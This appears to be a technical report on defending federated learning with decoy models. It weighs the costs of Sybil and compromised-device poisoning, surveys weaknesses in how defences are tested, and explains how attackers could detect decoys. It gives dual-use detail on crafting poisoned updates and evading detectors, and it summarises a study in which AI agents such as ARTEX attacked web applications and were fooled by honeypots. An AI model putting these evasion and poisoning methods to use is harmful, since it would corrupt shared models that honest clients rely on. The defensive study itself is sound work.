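The number of rounds an attacker needs is only one part of the effort an attack takes. The attacker also needs computation, for example to train poisoned models or search for updates that will pass a defence, and must obtain the identities or hijacked devices that let it take part. It may also miss the chance to use the same clients against another system.

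When a defender deceives a malicious client instead of removing it, the attacker keeps the client's identity but wastes computation and time on a model that nobody uses. If the defender removes the client, the attacker loses that identity but stops wasting computation on it. Which response hurts the attacker more depends mainly on how hard it is to enroll a new client.

### Fake clients and compromised devices

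An attacker can run many fake clients on one computer by emulating phones, and it only has to get them past registration. To compromise genuine clients, it has to break into other people's devices with malware or phishing, or buy access from someone who has. *Fake or Compromised?* estimates the difference in cost for a system of internet-connected cameras or routers. It assumes that a hijacked device costs one dollar and that only 1% of such devices run the application being trained. An attacker who wants 100 compromised clients must buy about 10,000 devices for 10,000 dollars. One who wants 100 fake clients can buy any 100 devices for 100 dollars. Emulated clients might cost even less.

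For the higher price, the attacker gets real data. It can use them to work out what honest updates look like and then find the most harmful update that the server's aggregation rule will accept. A fake client has no data. In the simplest attack, the attacker picks a random, useless model $w'$, and every fake client sends

$$\lambda\,(w' - w_t)$$

where $w_t$ is the current global model and $\lambda$ is a large number. This pulls the global model towards the useless one.

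The paper compares these attackers, and mixtures of the two, on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 original clients. The server selected 25 of them in each round, and the attacker controlled 10% of all clients.

| Attacker's clients | Price in dollars | Accuracy lost with the median (points) | Accuracy lost with Multi-Krum (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 fake | 112 | 27.0 | 1.3 |
| 1 compromised, 110 fake | 111 | 42.5 | 35.2 |
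| 5 compromised, 106 fake | 500 | 42.6 | 47.8 |
| 100 compromised | 10,000 | 43.0 | 49.3 |

The mixed attackers did nearly as much damage as the most expensive attacker. They trained an image generator on the data from a few compromised devices and gave the artificial images to their fake clients. Reusing the original images instead, with five compromised devices and Multi-Krum, lowered accuracy by only 6.5 points. The prices leave out the computing needed to train the generator. The comparison also favours attackers with real data, because their updates, unlike those of the purely fake clients, were designed for the server's particular rule.

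These results suggest that much of a compromised device's value to the attacker lies in its data. Once the attacker has copied the data, neither using a decoy nor removing the device takes it back. The attacker can still use the data to equip new fake clients, even if the server never trusts the original device again.

### A simple cost model

Suppose the server deceives $K$ clients, each of which takes part in $R$ rounds before the attacker gives up or finds out. If taking part costs the attacker $c$ per client per round, and a new client costs $p$, then

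$$C_{\text{held}} = K R c, \qquad C_{\text{removed}} = K p$$

The attacker loses more from being held in a decoy than from a single removal when $R > p/c$. Only rounds in which the server selects the client count towards $R$. If the server selects a tenth of all clients in each round, it takes about 500 rounds of training for a client to be selected 50 times.

All the figures in this table are invented.

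| | Cheap fake clients | Compromised devices |
|---|---|---|
| Clients held, $K$ | 100 | 100 |
| Rounds each takes part in, $R$ | 50 | 50 |
| Attacker's cost per client-round, $c$ | 0.001 dollars | 0.0002 dollars |
| **Cost of being held** | **5 dollars** | **1 dollar** |
| Price of a new client, $p$ | 0.10 dollars | 100 dollars |
| **Cost of replacing all clients** | **10 dollars** | **10,000 dollars** |
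| Rounds at which the costs are equal, $p/c$ | 100 | 500,000 |

Each round costs the attacker less on compromised devices, because the owners pay for the electricity and the attacker pays only for sending instructions. A decoy that keeps compromised phones busy therefore wastes their owners' resources and hardly any of the attacker's.

On these figures, removal costs the attacker twice as much as deception when its clients are fake, and 10,000 times as much when they are compromised. Deception compares worse with removal, perhaps surprisingly, when clients are expensive, because the attacker has already paid for them and a decoy lets it keep them.

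The advantage of removal depends on whether the server can recognise a device that comes back. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, in *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings*, describe "churners", Sybil clients that leave and rejoin so that the server cannot connect their earlier and later behaviour. They mention two barriers, CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep out automated programs) and cryptographic keys tied to a device. Without a device key, a hijacked phone could rejoin under a new name without its owner noticing. If a new name costs 10 cents, replacing 100 clients costs 10 dollars instead of 10,000. Churning also weakens deception, because an attacker that routinely renews its identities escapes each decoy without noticing it, so $R$ can't exceed the length of a client's stay.

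An attacker who keeps returning also has to buy new clients repeatedly. Suppose the server needs five rounds of evidence to remove a fake client. Over 50 rounds of participation, the attacker would need ten sets of identities, costing 100 dollars, and would spend the same 5 dollars on computation as before. A deceived attacker would need only one set, costing 10 dollars, and so would save 90 dollars. However, deception would protect the genuine model, which each new set of clients could otherwise poison until the server removed it. Maximizing the attacker's spending is therefore a poor aim on its own.

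The attacker could also lose income by tying up compromised devices. If it could otherwise rent out each device for 50 cents per round (also an invented figure), holding 100 of them for 50 rounds would cost it 2,500 dollars, still only a quarter of the price of replacing them. The real loss is probably smaller, because a hijacked camera can take part in a training round and do other work on the same day.

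### Attackers with little computation to waste

In the model, every client computes its own update, but an attacker can compute one update and have all its clients send it. *Fabricated Flips* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that works this way and needs no training data. In the example with 100 fake clients, about ten take part in an average round, so one calculation replaces ten and the computing bill falls from 5 dollars to 50 cents.

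In each round, the attacker uses the latest global model to make artificial images. One version of the attack starts with random pixels and adjusts a single filter layer until the model gives every class roughly the same probability. The other trains a small generator to produce images that the model does not recognise as a chosen class. The attacker then labels the images wrongly and trains the global model on them. To avoid making a suspiciously large change, it adds a penalty to the training objective:

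$$L_d = \lVert w - w_t \rVert_2 - \lVert w_t - w_{t-1} \rVert_2$$

The first term is the size of the attacker's change, and the second is the size of the global model's last change, which is fixed within a round. So in practice the penalty discourages large updates.

Huang and colleagues tested the attack with 100 clients, a fifth of them malicious. Against Multi-Krum, either version of the attack cut the highest accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 50% to about 25%. The attacker made 50 images per round, and adjusting the filter layer took 5 to 10 passes for each image. This may be more work than one honest client does, but it hardly increases when the attacker adds clients.

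Skipping the training altogether is risky for the attacker. When the malicious clients sent models with random parameters, only 2.6% passed Multi-Krum on FashionMNIST and 6.6% on CIFAR-10. Skipping only the training of the filter layer was more successful. Against Multi-Krum, the attack was then almost as effective on CIFAR-10 as with a trained layer, though it did only about half as much damage on FashionMNIST. By contrast, the attack that pulls the global model towards a random one needs only a subtraction and a multiplication for each parameter.

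Other attackers, at the opposite extreme, search for an update that will defeat a particular defence. Zhang and colleagues measured the computing time of attacks on a small MNIST network. The slowest was the attack from *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, which repeatedly simulates Krum to find an update that Krum will select. It took 97 times as long as normal training. If normal training costs 0.001 dollars per round, as in the invented example, 500 rounds of this search would cost 48.50 dollars even if the attacker ran it only once per round. Replacing 100 fake clients would cost 10 dollars, so a decoy would cost this attacker more than a single removal.

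Such an attacker may have an alternative that needs less computation. Averaged over all the defences in Zhang and colleagues' tests, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 71.2% without an attack, 50.5% under the computationally heavy search and 50.3% under random noise. Noise won't work against every defence, as the random models in *Fabricated Flips* showed. But if decoys made computation the main burden, many attackers could switch to a simpler method that does nearly as much damage.

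### When delay matters more than expense

A deception that costs the attacker one dollar can still defeat it if training ends on a fixed date. Suppose training stops after round $T$, and the server flags all the attacker's clients in round $t_0$. The attacker discovers this after another $H$ rounds, takes $a$ rounds to enrol new clients, and then needs $n$ rounds to poison the model. It runs out of time if

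$$t_0 + H + a + n > T$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that training lasts 200 rounds, the server flags the attacker's clients in round 20, and the attacker then needs 10 rounds to enroll new clients and 50 more to poison the model. If the server openly removes the flagged clients, the attacker can finish by round 80. If the server silently excludes them and the attacker takes 10 rounds to notice, it can finish by round 90. Decoys prevent the poisoning only if they fool the attacker for more than 120 rounds. A decoy that fails after 100 rounds wastes a lot of the attacker's time, but the attacker can still poison the model by round 180.

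The number of rounds needed may also fall as training goes on. *Fake or Compromised?* reports an experiment with norm bounding, which shortens any update above a fixed size. Honest updates shrank as the model converged, while malicious ones stayed at the limit. After about round 1,500 of 2,000, each malicious update was larger than a typical honest one and so had more influence. Huang and colleagues also found their attack weak in early rounds, when the global model was too poor to guide it. A decoy that releases such attackers near the end of training has wasted only the rounds that were least useful to them. If poisoning takes 10 rounds at that stage instead of 50, the decoy in the example must last for more than 160 rounds.

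Faster training also leaves the attacker less time. *Decoding FL Defenses*, by Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, revisits an MNIST experiment that ran a slow algorithm for 2,000 rounds. In that experiment, an attack lowered accuracy from 96% to 81%. With federated averaging and better settings, the model reached 98% in 50 rounds, and the same kind of attack lowered accuracy only to 96%. The paper attributes the improvement to the attacker having less time to poison the model. An operator who can train this much faster may get the benefit of delaying the attacker without deception.

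Delay is worth less if the operator has no deadline, because the attacker can try again later. An attacker may also be able to postpone the end of training. Fung and colleagues show this for systems that stop when the model's error or the size of its updates levels off. With five Sybils and ten honest clients, the attacker could prolong training for as long as they wanted. Multi-Krum did not prevent this when it was set to expect only two malicious clients. If some of an attacker's clients were in a decoy and others had escaped suspicion, the second group could prolong training in this way to gain time. The honest clients would then have to train for the extra rounds.

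### Weaknesses in ordinary tests of defences

A test of deception can go wrong in all the ways that tests of other defences can. Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 papers on defences against poisoning, identified six common pitfalls, and showed the effects of each in their own experiments.

| Pitfall | How common it was | An example of its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Easy datasets | About 30% relied on MNIST | With 20% malicious clients, the trimmed mean lost under 1% accuracy on MNIST and up to 50% on CIFAR-10 |
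| Similar data on every client | About 50% | On FashionMNIST under attack, accuracy with the trimmed mean was 80% with moderately uneven data and 59% with very uneven data |
| Slow training algorithms | About 40% | An attack lowered MNIST accuracy by 15 points with slow training and 2 points with fast training |
| Limited settings | Only 24% tested systems that draw a few clients from a very large number | Plain averaging withstood an attack when under 2% of about 300,000 clients were malicious |
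| Simple attacks | About 40% | A detector that was perfect on MNIST missed every malicious client when the attack was designed to evade it |
| Overall accuracy only | Only 4% reported results for individual clients | On a handwriting dataset under attack, overall accuracy was 66%, but most clients had less |

In their large-scale experiment, Khan and colleagues trained a language model on posts from Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, and treated each user as a client. Many studies assume that 20% of clients are malicious, which here would be about 60,000. At the price given in *Fake or Compromised?*, compromising that many genuine clients would cost 6 million dollars. A test that assumes an attacker who can spend that much should not count a few dollars of wasted computation as a deterrent.

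Decoys would also reach few attackers in this system. The server selected 50 clients in each of 1,500 rounds, so clients took part an average of 0.25 times. Only about one in eight participating clients would have returned for a second round, so a server that flags a client after its first update would usually have no later chance to send it a decoy. This problem would not appear in tests with ten or 100 clients that take part repeatedly.

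FLDetector, the detector in the table, predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones and flags clients whose updates repeatedly differ from the prediction. Khan and colleagues designed an attack that makes the same prediction and stays close to it. With 20% malicious clients and federated averaging, FLDetector missed all of them on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, it missed 67% and wrongly flagged 17% of honest clients. If a deceptive defence had used this detector, most of the attackers would have received the genuine model.

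A test also needs several attacks and datasets. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, ALIE lowered average accuracy on MNIST from 95.1% to 57.6%, but on CIFAR-10 only from 71.2% to 70.1%. They suggest that the method ALIE uses to set the size of the change gave values too small for CIFAR-10. A deceptive defence tested only against ALIE on CIFAR-10 would look successful even if it did nothing. The share of malicious clients also matters. When it rose from 10% to 48% in their MNIST tests, average accuracy under model poisoning fell by about 35% with Krum but by only about 1% with FLTrust.

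### Extra requirements for testing deception

Silent exclusion is the right baseline for the attacker's costs as well as for accuracy, because it also wastes the attacker's work. If clients take part in $R_{\text{decoy}}$ rounds before the attacker gives up under deception and $R_{\text{silent}}$ under silent exclusion, the extra cost is

$$K c\,(R_{\text{decoy}} - R_{\text{silent}})$$

Using the invented figures for fake clients, suppose an attacker gives up after 50 rounds with decoys and after 15 with silent exclusion. The attacker spends 5 dollars with decoys, but only 3.50 dollars of that is extra cost caused by the decoys. For an attacker who follows a fixed plan, the extra cost is zero.

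Measuring these numbers requires attackers who can stop or change their methods. Researchers have to decide in advance what would make an automated attacker do either, such as 50 rounds without progress, and the result will depend heavily on that choice. Human attackers would provide better evidence about persistence. Researchers should record changes of method separately from giving up, because an attacker who switches from a laborious search to an easy, effective attack has not lost much.

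Some attackers will still be active when the experiment ends. Suppose that 8 of 20 give up after an average of 30 rounds and the other 12 are still trying after 100. Reporting an average of 30 would be misleading, since the average for all 20 must be at least 72. A better measure is the share of attackers still active after each round. Medical researchers do the same when some patients are still alive at the end of a study.

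At least one group of attackers should know that the server may use decoys and how it makes them, but not which clients it has flagged. These attackers should be allowed to use some of their clients to check the models they receive, or to leave and rejoin regularly. Checking counts as effort lost to deception, even for an attacker who is never fooled. Comparing this group with a second one that knows nothing about decoys would show how much of the effect depends on secrecy.

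The test should also report the genuine model's accuracy at the end of training. *Fake or Compromised?* and Huang and colleagues use the highest accuracy the model reached in any round. That figure would barely change if an attacker escaped from a decoy and ruined the model in the last ten rounds, which is the failure a test of delay needs to detect.

Finally, the test has to count the resources the defender uses. Detection alone can be slow. In Zhang and colleagues' measurements, FoolsGold took 1,634 times as long as plain averaging, while most rules based on robust statistics took 15 to 53 times as long. A deceptive defence also has to build the decoys and store enough past updates to keep them consistent. Khan and colleagues needed about 200 gigabytes to store every client's updates over 1,000 rounds of training on MNIST, a small task. Storing updates for only a tenth of the clients might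 take 20 gigabytes, and larger models would need far more. If building the decoys cost the server 20 dollars in the invented example, it would spend almost 6 dollars for every extra dollar the attacker lost. That could still be worthwhile if the delay kept the attacker away from the genuine model until training ended.

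## Can the attacker tell that it is being deceived?

A decoy model delays an attacker only until the attacker recognizes it as a decoy. In the timing example above, the decoy had to go undetected for more than 120 rounds, and the attacker could check it whenever the server selected one of the attacker's clients.

No published federated-learning study appears to have tested an attacker that suspects deception. In the ICC paper by Masse and colleagues, the GAN's own discriminator tests whether the counterfeit looks authentic. The thesis summary from Avignon University lists three criteria for a good decoy but does not mention an attacker who checks for one. The best available guides are an analysis of what an attacker could measure and evidence from network security, where attackers have been detecting honeypots for more than twenty years.

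### What can give a decoy away?

The simplest check is to run the model on data whose correct answers the attacker knows. Honest clients can do this too. *CELEST* (2022) describes a federated system for detecting cyber threats in which each client evaluates the global model it receives on its own dataset. An attacker also has the last genuine model for comparison, so it can easily see a sudden drop in accuracy. An attacker planting a backdoor would find the drop suspicious because it expects accuracy to stay high, but one trying to ruin the model expects accuracy to fall.

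The attacker can also watch how the model changes over time. A genuine model usually changes a lot in early rounds and less as it converges, so a decoy that changes little at the start or a lot near the end will look odd. A decoy that learns only from suspects' updates may also stop improving. Suppose an attacker has hijacked a hospital's client that holds only adults' X-rays. The genuine model would keep improving on children's X-rays because other hospitals have them, but the decoy would not. An attacker with some public X-rays of children could notice this.

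A third clue is how strongly the model responds to the attacker's updates. If the response is too weak, the attacker learns that its updates did not count, just as it would under silent exclusion. The response can also be too strong: an attacker that knows the server uses the median won't expect an update of −10 to pull a parameter from 2.0 down to 1.09. The decoy therefore has to respond as a model would under the server's usual rule. A decoy that moved every parameter in the direction chosen by a PoisonedFL attacker would pass that attack's own test, but a more careful attacker would find it implausible, because honest updates should have pushed some parameters the other way.

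### When one attacker's clients receive different models

An attacker who controls two clients in the same round can compare the global models they receive. Ordinary federated averaging sends every client in a round the same model, so any difference shows that the server is treating the two clients differently. This check requires no data or knowledge of what the model should look like, so making the decoy more realistic does not help the defender.

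Suppose an attacker has $m$ Sybil clients in a round, and the server flags each one independently with probability $p$ and sends it the decoy. The chance that all of them receive the decoy is $p^m$, and the chance that none do is $(1-p)^m$. The chance of a mismatch is therefore

$$1 - p^m - (1-p)^m$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $m = 5$, this is about 41%.

| Attacker's clients in the round | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.9$ | $p = 0.99$ |
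|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 18% | 2% |
| 5 | 94% | 41% | 5% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 65% | 10% |
| 50 | Over 99.9% | 99.5% | 39% |

Only clients in the same round count towards $m$. If the server draws a tenth of all clients each round, an attacker with 50 clients will have five in an average round. But the risk of a mismatch grows over successive rounds if the server flags clients afresh in each one. With five of the attacker's clients per round and $p = 0.9$, the chance of at least one mismatch within five rounds is about 93%.

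The server can reduce the risk by remembering its flags and waiting before it sends any decoys. If the same five clients take part twice and the detector's errors are independent, each client has a 99% chance of being flagged by the end of the second round, and the chance of a mismatch falls to 5%. In the meantime, the server can silently exclude suspicious updates, though the attacker can then see that the updates failed.

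The server could also flag clients in groups. It would link clients that seem to belong together, for instance because their updates are unusually similar, and send the decoy to the whole group or to none of it. If the links are correct, the attacker never sees a mismatch between the models its clients receive. Suppose the server flags a group of five when at least three members look malicious. If the detector recognises each malicious client with 90% probability, the server would flag the attacker's group 99.1% of the time. If the detector wrongly flags each honest client with 1% probability, the server would flag a group of five honest clients only about once in 100,000 times. If one suspicious member were enough, it would flag about 5% of honest groups.

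These figures again assume independent errors, which is optimistic. Five children's hospitals might all send similar, unusual updates, so the server could link them and then flag all five. Mismatches can also still occur if the server fails to link every Sybil client. If it leaves each Sybil client out of a flagged group with 5% probability, but still flags 90% of those it leaves out, the chance of a mismatch is about 2.5%, still far below 41%. But all the flagged clients would need the same decoy, so the server couldn't tailor one to each client.

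A mismatch is weaker evidence of deception in systems that routinely send different models to different clients, such as those that train a separate model for each group of clients with similar data. An attacker in such a system would need other evidence.

### How accurate should the decoy be?

A decoy accurate enough to convince a backdoor attacker is also a useful model, and the server would be giving it to a client it has flagged as hostile. A less accurate decoy gives away less, but the attacker is more likely to notice it.

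How much accuracy the server can hold back depends on how much data the attacker has. Suppose the genuine model's accuracy is $a$ and the attacker tests the decoy on $n$ examples. If the attacker becomes suspicious when the result is three standard errors too low, it will typically notice a shortfall of about

$$3\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

If $a$ is 90%, an attacker with 100 examples can detect a shortfall of 9 percentage points. With 600 examples it can detect 3.7 points, and by pooling 600 examples from each of 50 hijacked devices it can detect about half a point. To fool the attacker with pooled examples, a decoy would have to be almost as good as the genuine model. The server can use a worse decoy against an attacker whose fake clients have no real data, unless the attacker can find suitable public examples.

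The server might be able to make the decoy accurate only on the kinds of data the suspect holds. The server would have to infer those kinds from the suspect's updates, and an attacker with a more varied test set would still notice.

Giving the attacker an accurate model is a drawback compared with removal, but not compared with silent exclusion, which gives it the genuine model. The drawback matters most when the attacker wants the model for itself. *FedThief* (2025) studies attackers who damage the shared model while keeping a better one for themselves, and measures the performance gap between the two. An accurate decoy could help such an attacker even if the sabotage failed. It could also help a backdoor attacker prepare attacks for clients that the server does not yet suspect.

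The conflict mostly disappears when the attacker only wants to ruin the model, because a convincing decoy then performs badly and gives away little of value. The attackers in *FedThief* also expect the shared model to get worse, so such a decoy would look right to them.

The backdoor attacker may be the more important case in practice. *CARVY-FL* (2026) treats a backdoor combined with model replacement as its main threat, partly because this attack is hard to detect.

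### How attackers recognise decoys in network security

Honeypot designers face a similar conflict. In *SoK: Honeypots & LLMs, More Than the Sum of Their Parts?*, Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) explain that simple simulated systems are safe but easy to recognise, while real systems set up as bait are more convincing but riskier and harder to run. They sort the ways of recognising honeypots into four categories, each with a rough counterpart in federated learning.

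| How attackers recognise a honeypot | Possible counterpart for a decoy model |
|---|---|
| Its contents do not fit what it claims to be | Accuracy or parameters that do not fit the stage of training |
| It behaves unrealistically, for example by responding too slowly | A model that arrives late because the server had to build it |
| Its actions have no real effects | A backdoor that never appears in the finished product |
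| Several weak clues together reveal it | Small oddities that add up over many rounds |

The lack of real effects is the hardest of these to hide. A simulated machine may report that it has sent a file when no file has left the network. Likewise, an attacker with access to the finished product can check whether a trigger that works on the decoy also works there. No improvement to the decoy would prevent this check, although training may be over by then.

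Decoys are also easier to recognise when many defenders use the same design. Bridges and colleagues cite a study that found more than 19,000 honeypots on the internet using 20 signatures, based on the default responses of open-source honeypots. Knowing what to look for helps AI attackers too. Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *Rouxii*, present an AI system that tests networks by attacking them. According to *Say Shibboleth* (2026), the system correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt included specific clues, compared with 19% without them. Decoy models might also be easier to recognise if many operators built them with the same published method.

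The closest analogue to a decoy model comes from web security. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) planted fake pages and passwords in web applications. When a client used one or sent certain kinds of attack, the defence redirected all its later requests to an isolated copy of the application. One of the attackers was ARTEX, an AI framework that criminals and spies have used in real intrusions. It compromised 20 of 40 real applications without the defence and none with it, although nine of the 40 had no valid run with the defence. On 14 of the 40, its attack succeeded against the copy instead.

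ARTEX had instructions to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts, but it still reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs across two versions of the defence. In another seven runs, it recorded a planted secret but questioned it. Its doubts came from consistency checks. In one run, for example, it found that a fake page always returned the same secret and reported success even for a request that should have failed. An attacker might similarly become suspicious of a decoy model that rewarded every harmful update equally.

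Recognising one fake did not always make ARTEX suspicious of others. In ten runs it identified something as a decoy or trap in its report, but in five of these it still presented another planted value as genuine. Claude Opus 4.8, the other attacker, never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs, so attackers differ in how easily they are fooled.

The results may not apply to Sybil attackers. Roh and colleagues gave each attacker its own connection to the application, so the defence never had to recognise one attacker behind several identities. They did not test attackers that had a procedure for detecting deception. Deceiving attackers was also easier in their setting because the copy was a working application on which attacks could really succeed, whereas a server cannot copy federated training so easily.

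### Deception as a signalling game

An attacker who notices something odd must still decide whether to act on it. Game theorists model such situations as signalling games, in which a sender with private information chooses what to show, and a receiver updates its belief about that information and then acts. Here the server is the sender, because it knows which clients have decoys, and the attacker is the receiver.

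In many signalling games, the receiver cannot detect a lie directly. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018), in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, add a detector that gives a warning with probability $\beta$ when the sender is deceptive and with probability $\alpha$ when it is honest. If the attacker initially thinks there is a probability $q$ that it has a decoy, a warning changes this to

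$$\Pr(\text{decoy} \mid \text{warning}) = \frac{\beta q}{\beta q + \alpha(1-q)}$$

One of their examples uses $\beta = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.3$. If $q$ is 10%, a warning raises the attacker's belief to 25%, and the absence of one lowers it to about 1.6%. A single warning may therefore not change its plans. But a poisoning attacker can check again in later rounds. If the warnings are independent, three in a row raise its belief to 75%, and four to 90%.

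Pawlick and colleagues found that when one type of system is much more common than the other, the receiver does best to ignore the detector and assume it faces the common type. This suggests that decoys are safer when attackers think they are rare. An overly suspicious attacker also harms itself. With these figures, an attacker that abandoned a client after one warning would lose 30% of its clients that have the genuine model in each round.

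### Can the mere possibility of decoys deter an attacker?

*Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calculates what share of a network's machines should be honeypots. Each machine appears active or inactive. Real machines appear active with a fixed probability $\gamma$, and the defender chooses how often honeypots appear active. The attacker sees only whether a machine appears active, then decides whether to attack it. It gains by attacking a real machine and loses by attacking a honeypot.

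Let $A$ be the attacker's gain from attacking an active real machine divided by its loss from attacking an active honeypot, and let $B$ be the same ratio for inactive machines. The attacker's behaviour changes when the share of honeypots crosses two thresholds:

$$p_1 = \frac{A\gamma}{1 + A\gamma}, \qquad p_2 = \frac{A\gamma + B(1-\gamma)}{1 + A\gamma + B(1-\gamma)}$$

| Share of honeypots | What the attacker does |
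|---|---|
| Below $p_1$ | Attacks every machine |
| Between $p_1$ and $p_2$ | Attacks all inactive machines and some active ones |
| Above $p_2$ | Attacks some active machines and no inactive ones |

The defender's best share of honeypots is always at one of the thresholds. Below $p_2$, an extra honeypot is worth running because it attracts attacks, unless it pushes the share past $p_1$ and changes the attacker's behaviour. Above $p_2$, the attacker is already so cautious that extra honeypots only add to the running costs.

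In the paper's example, $A$ is 3/11 and $B$ is 1/2. When real machines were active half the time, the best honeypot share was just above $p_2$, and Xu and colleagues used 28.9%. About 35% of inactive machines were honeypots, above the 33% at which attacking stops being worthwhile, so the attacker left inactive machines alone but still attacked active ones 80% of the time. When real machines were active 85% of the time, the best share was just below $p_1$, and they used 17.8%. The attacker attacked every machine, so the honeypots absorbed some attacks but deterred none.

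The percentages do not apply to federated learning, mainly because a poisoning attacker loses so little by training on a decoy. In the example, the attacker loses 110 units by attacking an active honeypot and gains 30 by attacking an active real machine. If it lost only 1 unit by attacking any honeypot and the gains stayed the same, the thresholds for $\gamma = 0.5$ would rise to about 94% and 95%, so almost every model would have to be a decoy before the attacker held back.

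The attacker in this game also knows the share of honeypots, which the defender fixes in advance. In federated learning, the server sends decoys only to clients it suspects, so an attacker can lower its chance of receiving one by attacking less conspicuously. The attacker can also learn much more from a model with millions of parameters than from a signal with two values.

In the game, whether the attacker faces a honeypot in one round does not depend on earlier rounds. In practice, a flagged client would probably keep receiving decoys, so the attacker would accumulate evidence of the deception. When Xu and colleagues simulated players who learn from experience, the strategies took roughly 10,000 rounds to settle, much longer than most federated training lasts.

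The evidence that suspicion slows people down is better. *Rouxii* describes the Tularosa study, which involved 130 professionals who attack systems to test their security. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, participants who were told that deception might be present made less progress and spent more effort, even when they could not reliably identify the decoys. Bridges and colleagues suggest this may be because attackers want to rule out a honeypot before using a valuable or secret technique. A human poisoner might similarly spend time checking models before committing their best clients.

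## What happens to honest clients?

Every detector makes mistakes, so a server that deceives suspects will also deceive some honest clients. Suppose 50 of 1,000 clients are malicious, and the detector flags 95% of the malicious clients and 5% of the honest ones. On average, it flags 47.5 malicious clients and 47.5 of the 950 honest ones. Half of the clients that receive the decoy are therefore honest, even though the detector classifies 95% of all clients correctly.

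More generally, if a share $m$ of the clients is malicious and the detector catches a share $d$ of them and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, the honest share of those it flags is

$$\frac{f(1-m)}{f(1-m) + dm}$$

The table keeps the same detector and changes only the number of attackers.

| Malicious clients out of 1,000 | Malicious clients flagged | Honest clients flagged | Honest share of those flagged |
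|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 100% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 49.5 | 84% |
| 50 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| 200 | 190 | 40 | 17% |

Experiments often assume that at least 20% of clients are malicious, which makes deceiving honest clients by mistake look like a smaller problem than it would be in a large system with few attackers. With 50 attackers, the detector would have to flag fewer than 0.6% of honest clients for them to make up less than a tenth of the clients deceived.

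### How often do detectors flag honest clients?

*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* compares its own detector, SafeFL, with seven others. In the CIFAR-10 tests, all 100 clients took part in each of 1,500 rounds. The data were non-IID, with half of the images in each class going to one group of ten clients and the rest spread over the other groups. The table shows results without an attack and with 30 malicious clients using a strong adaptive attack. The last column is calculated from the error rates.

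| Detector | Honest clients flagged, no attack | Honest clients flagged, under attack | Malicious clients missed | Honest share of those flagged under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 43% | 18% | 34% | 39% |
| FLDetector | 35% | 13% | 20% | 27% |
| FLTrust | 18% | 27% | 37% | 50% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 5% | 22% | 45% | 48% |
| SafeFL (better version) | 0% | 6% | 3% | 13% |

This report swaps the paper's labels for the two error rates under attack, because the paper's overall accuracies only add up that way. For FLAME, flagging 18% of 70 honest clients and missing 34% of 30 malicious ones makes about 23 mistakes, which matches the reported accuracy of 77%. The results without an attack are unaffected, because every mistake then concerns an honest client. In those results, FLAME and FLDetector flagged between 32% and 48% of clients across all five datasets in the study.

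Even SafeFL would deceive many honest clients if attackers were rare. If 50 of 1,000 clients were malicious and its error rates under attack stayed the same, 54% of the clients it flagged would be honest. Detection was also less accurate when clients' data was more uneven. When each client had images from only three of the ten classes, the share of clients classified correctly under the adaptive attack fell from 95% to 92% for SafeFL and from 85% to 74% for FLDetector.

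*FLAegis* (Mármol Campos, González-Vidal and colleagues, 2025) tested other detectors on 50 clients with non-IID handwritten characters. One of them, SignGuard, looks for updates with an unusual size or pattern of positive and negative values. In tests with ALIE, it classified about 85% of clients correctly when between 0 and 20% were malicious. It therefore wrongly flagged about 15% of honest clients when there were no attackers. With more attackers, its accuracy fell to about 60%, though this figure combines mistakes about honest and malicious clients.

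### Which honest clients are most at risk?

Many detectors assume most clients are honest. When FLAegis finds more than one group of updates, it divides the clients into two groups and flags the smaller one. If 44 hospitals treat mostly adults and six treat mostly children, those six could form the smaller group. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EnCAgg*, point out that honest updates may be scattered while carefully designed malicious ones form a tight cluster, so a detector can accept the wrong updates. They add that a method that always makes two groups may discard honest updates in a round with no attack.

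Clients with poor data are also at risk. Sameera K. M., Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025), in *GShield*, describe a detector that begins with several rounds in which it assumes there are no attackers. Even then, it divides the updates into two groups by direction and leaves out the smaller one. It calculates the average similarity $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the larger group, and in later rounds accepts a client with similarity $s$ only if

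$$\frac{|s - \mu|}{\sigma} \leq z$$

where $z$ is a chosen threshold. If $\mu$ is 0.8, $\sigma$ is 0.1 and $z$ is 2, the server rejects a client with a similarity of 0.55. The method deliberately filters out low-quality updates as well as malicious ones. Skipping a poor update may be sensible, but a client with a badly calibrated scanner has done nothing to justify a counterfeit model.

A third group is clients that the current model serves badly. Some systems try to help them by enlarging their updates. If $F_i$ is client $i$'s loss and $\Delta_i$ its ordinary update, the client sends $F_i^q \Delta_i$, where a larger $q$ gives more weight to clients with high losses. With $q = 1$, a client with a loss of 2.0 sends an update four times as large as it would with a loss of 0.5. *FUSE* (2026) notes that a server cannot distinguish this enlargement from an attacker's scaling by size alone. Its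 method uses a small trusted dataset to tell the two apart, but still rejected up to 9.7% of updates from honest clients with high losses, depending on the benchmark.

### What does a decoy do to an honest client?

The harm to an honest client depends on which attack the decoy imitates. If the server wrongly suspects the client of trying to ruin the model, a convincing decoy performs badly, and the client may use it for real decisions. A hospital that tests the model on its own patients might notice the poor performance, but it could blame its unusual data.

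A decoy for a backdoor attacker is more dangerous because it performs well on ordinary data but contains a working backdoor. Suppose an honest hospital and an attacker both receive this decoy, perhaps because the server has grouped them together. If the hospital uses the model, the attacker already knows a trigger that works on it, and the server has helped the attack succeed against a client it was meant to protect. No published study appears to have tested this, but the risk follows from how such a decoy has to work.

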